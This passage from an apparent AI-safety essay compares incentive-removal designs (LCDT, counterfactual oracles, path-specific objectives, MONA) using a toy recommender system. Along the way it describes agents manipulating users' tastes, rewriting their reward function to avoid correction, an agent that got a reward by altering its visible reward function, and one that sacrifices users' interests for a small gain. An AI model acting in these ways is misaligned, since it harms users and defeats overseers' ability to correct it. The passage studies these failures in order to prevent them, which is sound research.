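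Marking agents looks more like a question of fact than listing delicate variables, which is partly a moral judgement, as described earlier. Shimi and Hubinger suggest two ways to mark agents. A large language model may already represent agents as such, because it has to reproduce so much text about people and their aims. Or developers could train a system to imitate how people attribute beliefs and goals to things. Shimi and Hubinger expect the imitation to err on the side of caution, since people tend to see too many things as agents.

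Too many marks also cause trouble. If the model treats the program that measures bandwidth as an agent, it imputes an average saving of 0.025 to every action. All four actions then score 0.45, so the recommender's choice depends on how ties are broken.

Learned models may not have a separate node for each person. In a comment on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Holtman points out that one node might represent a large part of the surroundings, including people, vases and conveyor belts. Someone would have to split that node before marking the people. He thinks imperfect marking would still suppress some kinds of manipulation. A path-specific objective needs a similar split, because the designers can't impute taste separately if their model has only one node for "the user".

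*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the more basic difficulty that causal influence diagrams were introduced for a single agent in an otherwise random environment. The paper adds a second mouse to a standard example of a mouse looking for cheese. Neither mouse's strategy then makes sense without considering how each reasons about the other's reasoning. Similarly, a user who knows that a recommender learns from clicks may avoid clicking on a story they would like to read, so that they aren't shown more like it. Their decision depends on what they expect the recommender to do in general. Cutting the arrow from the present action doesn't remove that dependence, and a sensible imputed value has to take it into account.

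Statistics can also bring back an influence that the designers cut. A commenter on the LCDT proposal imagined an imperfect version of the agent that accepts it can't influence anyone, but notices how people behaved after similar agents took a certain action. The recommender's records would show that users clicked 80% of the time after it reshaped their taste. If it used that figure as its forecast, it would reshape taste again. Shimi replied that a true LCDT agent can learn such a relationship, but that its decision rule removes the relationship when the agent chooses.

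### Cutting the first link or the last

Holtman contrasts LCDT, which breaks the last link in the chain from the agent to people's decisions, with counterfactual oracles, which break the first. For the recommender, the first link runs from its action to the page the user receives, and the last leads to the user's click.

With the original four actions, both cuts lead to the same choice. If the first link is cut, the user in the model always receives the plain list, so saving bandwidth scores 0.3 and the other three actions score 0.2. The two cuts lead to different choices if the recommender has a fifth action, which is to compress its pages so heavily that nobody can read them. The smaller pages save 0.12, but no one clicks. The original, harmless way of saving bandwidth saves 0.1 and involves only traffic between the company's own servers.

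An agent with the last link cut knows that the pages shrink, but assumes that people click as before. With a uniform prior over five actions, it assumes a click probability of 0.34, so it scores unreadable pages at 0.46 and the harmless saving at 0.44. It gives up every click to save an extra 0.02. This illustrates the objection that an LCDT agent will accept any harm to people for a tiny gain elsewhere. The agent's model is also inconsistent in the same way as the one with the burnt kite, since users in it click on pages they can't read.

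With the first link cut, unreadable pages score only 0.2, because in the model the user receives the plain list and the company sends pages of the usual size. The agent therefore chooses the harmless saving. The agent's model is coherent, but the agent can't gain from anything that happens between its action and the user, including a legitimate saving on page size.

A company can cut the first link with a real experiment that shows some users the plain list regardless of what the recommender chose. But the experiment would be useless here, because those users' clicks would not depend on the recommender's choice. It works for an oracle because the oracle's answer also directly affects its score. Cutting the last link requires a model, because no experiment can show people one page and have them respond as if they had seen another.

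The position of the cut matters for a path-specific objective too. Suppose users with reshaped tastes also visit more often, which is worth 0.4. If the designers cut only the arrow from taste to clicks, reshaping scores 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, more than the 0.5 for better content. If they cut the arrow from the action to taste, reshaping scores only 0.2. Cutting the path where it enters the delicate variable blocks every later effect through that variable, including any the designers have forgotten. The agent that won a free rock by changing its visible reward function exploited this kind of gap.

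### The eight cases together

Several earlier sections described more than one method. The table uses imputed tastes for the recommender and, for the reward process, the design that ignores later changes to the reward function.

| Case | Arrow cut | Imputed value | Incentive removed | Influence remaining | Capability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocking the short path | from the agent's action and position to the person's position | the person's present position, or their position under a default | to push the person away | pushes by accident or as a tie-break | asking the person to move, or rescuing them |
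| Learner's future inputs, with context swapping | from a learner's action to the state it faces next | the state another learner left behind | to make its next inputs easier | lasting changes, when the learner returns to the same copy | investing now for a later reward |
| Users' preferences | from posts to later tastes | original tastes, or tastes under a default | to make users predictable | drift caused by accurate recommendations | broadening tastes on purpose |
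| Reward process | from later reward functions to later rewards and actions | the present reward function | to rewrite the function or avoid correction | accidental changes, and deliberate ones if others can read the function | seeking out corrections |
| Forecasts, with a counterfactual oracle | from the answer to its readers | the outcome when nobody reads the answer | to make forecasts come true | readers' reactions to published answers | accuracy once people have read the forecast |
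| Signalling game | from the signal to the opponent's decision | a fixed response | to deceive the opponent | false beliefs as a side effect | teaching, persuading and coordinating |
| Other agents' decisions, with LCDT | the last arrow into each agent node | an average over the agent's possible actions | to influence people or its later self | changing what people's decisions lead to | asking for help, or working for approval |
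| Language model, with MONA | from later rewards to utility | none, but an overseer's forecast is added | to set up later rewards | influence on the overseer within one step | strategies the overseer can't foresee |

In most rows, the lost capability uses the same causal path as the unwanted behaviour, as with the request and the shove. The diagram records only that an influence exists, so a cut can't separate its good uses from its bad ones. Under MONA, however, an overseer can restore some of the useful behaviour by approving it.

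### Are they all path-specific objectives?

Farquhar and colleagues (2022) claim to unify and generalise earlier proposals. They list decoupled approval, reward functions learned under a default policy, frozen models of preferences, using the present reward function, context swapping and Taylor's rule. They argue that each amounts to choosing a distribution for some variable and evaluating actions as if the variable followed it.

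The claim is right at this level of generality, and it is useful because it shows that all these methods need a trustworthy default and are safe only if the protected part of the world is stable. Farquhar and colleagues say that the earlier work did not acknowledge making such assumptions.

But not every proposal meets the conditions that Farquhar and colleagues set for their own method. Freezing a model of the user's original tastes meets them, but context swapping doesn't, because learners return to copies they have already changed. Decoupled approval and Taylor's original rule also fail, because their default comes from the agent's own behaviour. Judging the future by the present reward function meets the conditions only in the design that also ignores later changes to the agent's actions, and only if nobody else responds to the function. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the delicate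 state must not affect the robust state directly.

Describing these methods as special cases therefore doesn't give them the guarantee in Proposition 1. Each needs its own check of which paths remain open.

In the paper on MONA, Farquhar and colleagues say that the frozen model of a user's preferences can instead be classed as a special case of MONA, with approval but no reward from the environment. The two descriptions agree when the recommender makes a single decision, but differ over several decisions. Suppose better service today brings the user back tomorrow. A path-specific objective with frozen tastes counts tomorrow's clicks, while MONA counts them only to the extent that the overseer predicts them today.

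MONA isn't a path-specific objective, although its short horizon makes it resemble one. A path-specific objective uses an imputed value that has to be the same whatever the agent does, while MONA uses an overseer's approval, which is useful only if it varies with the action.

The 2022 paper's definition can reproduce the LCDT agent's scores, though the paper doesn't discuss LCDT. If the designers list the click as delicate and use a default policy that picks one of the four actions at random, the path-specific scores are 0.425 for the first three actions and 0.525 for saving bandwidth. LCDT can also come close to matching the path-specific agent. If LCDT's model marked taste as an agent and left the click unmarked, the LCDT agent would score better content at 0.6, saving bandwidth at 0.45 and the other two actions at 0.35. It would therefore improve the content, as the path-specific agent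 does.

For a single decision, LCDT is a path-specific objective whose delicate variables are other agents' decisions. When there are several decisions, a path-specific agent assumes that its later self will follow a given policy and respond to the situation it finds, so it can take one step expecting to take the next. An LCDT agent instead treats its later decisions as independent of what it does now. To reproduce this with a path-specific objective, designers would have to list the agent's own later actions as delicate. The general definition of path-specific objectives allows this, but Proposition 1 doesn't cover it.

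The imputed values can also differ. Suppose two friends always go to whichever of two restaurants the agent suggests, and the agent's prior gives each suggestion a probability of one half. If LCDT averages each friend's decision separately, the friends in its model go to different restaurants half the time. Under a path-specific objective with a single default action, they always go to the same one.

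Treating LCDT as a path-specific objective also means that Farquhar and colleagues' stability requirement applies to it. Designers who protect one variable, such as taste, can try to find out whether ordinary recommendations harm it. With LCDT, they would have to find out whether the agent's ordinary behavior harms any decision made by anyone it might affect.
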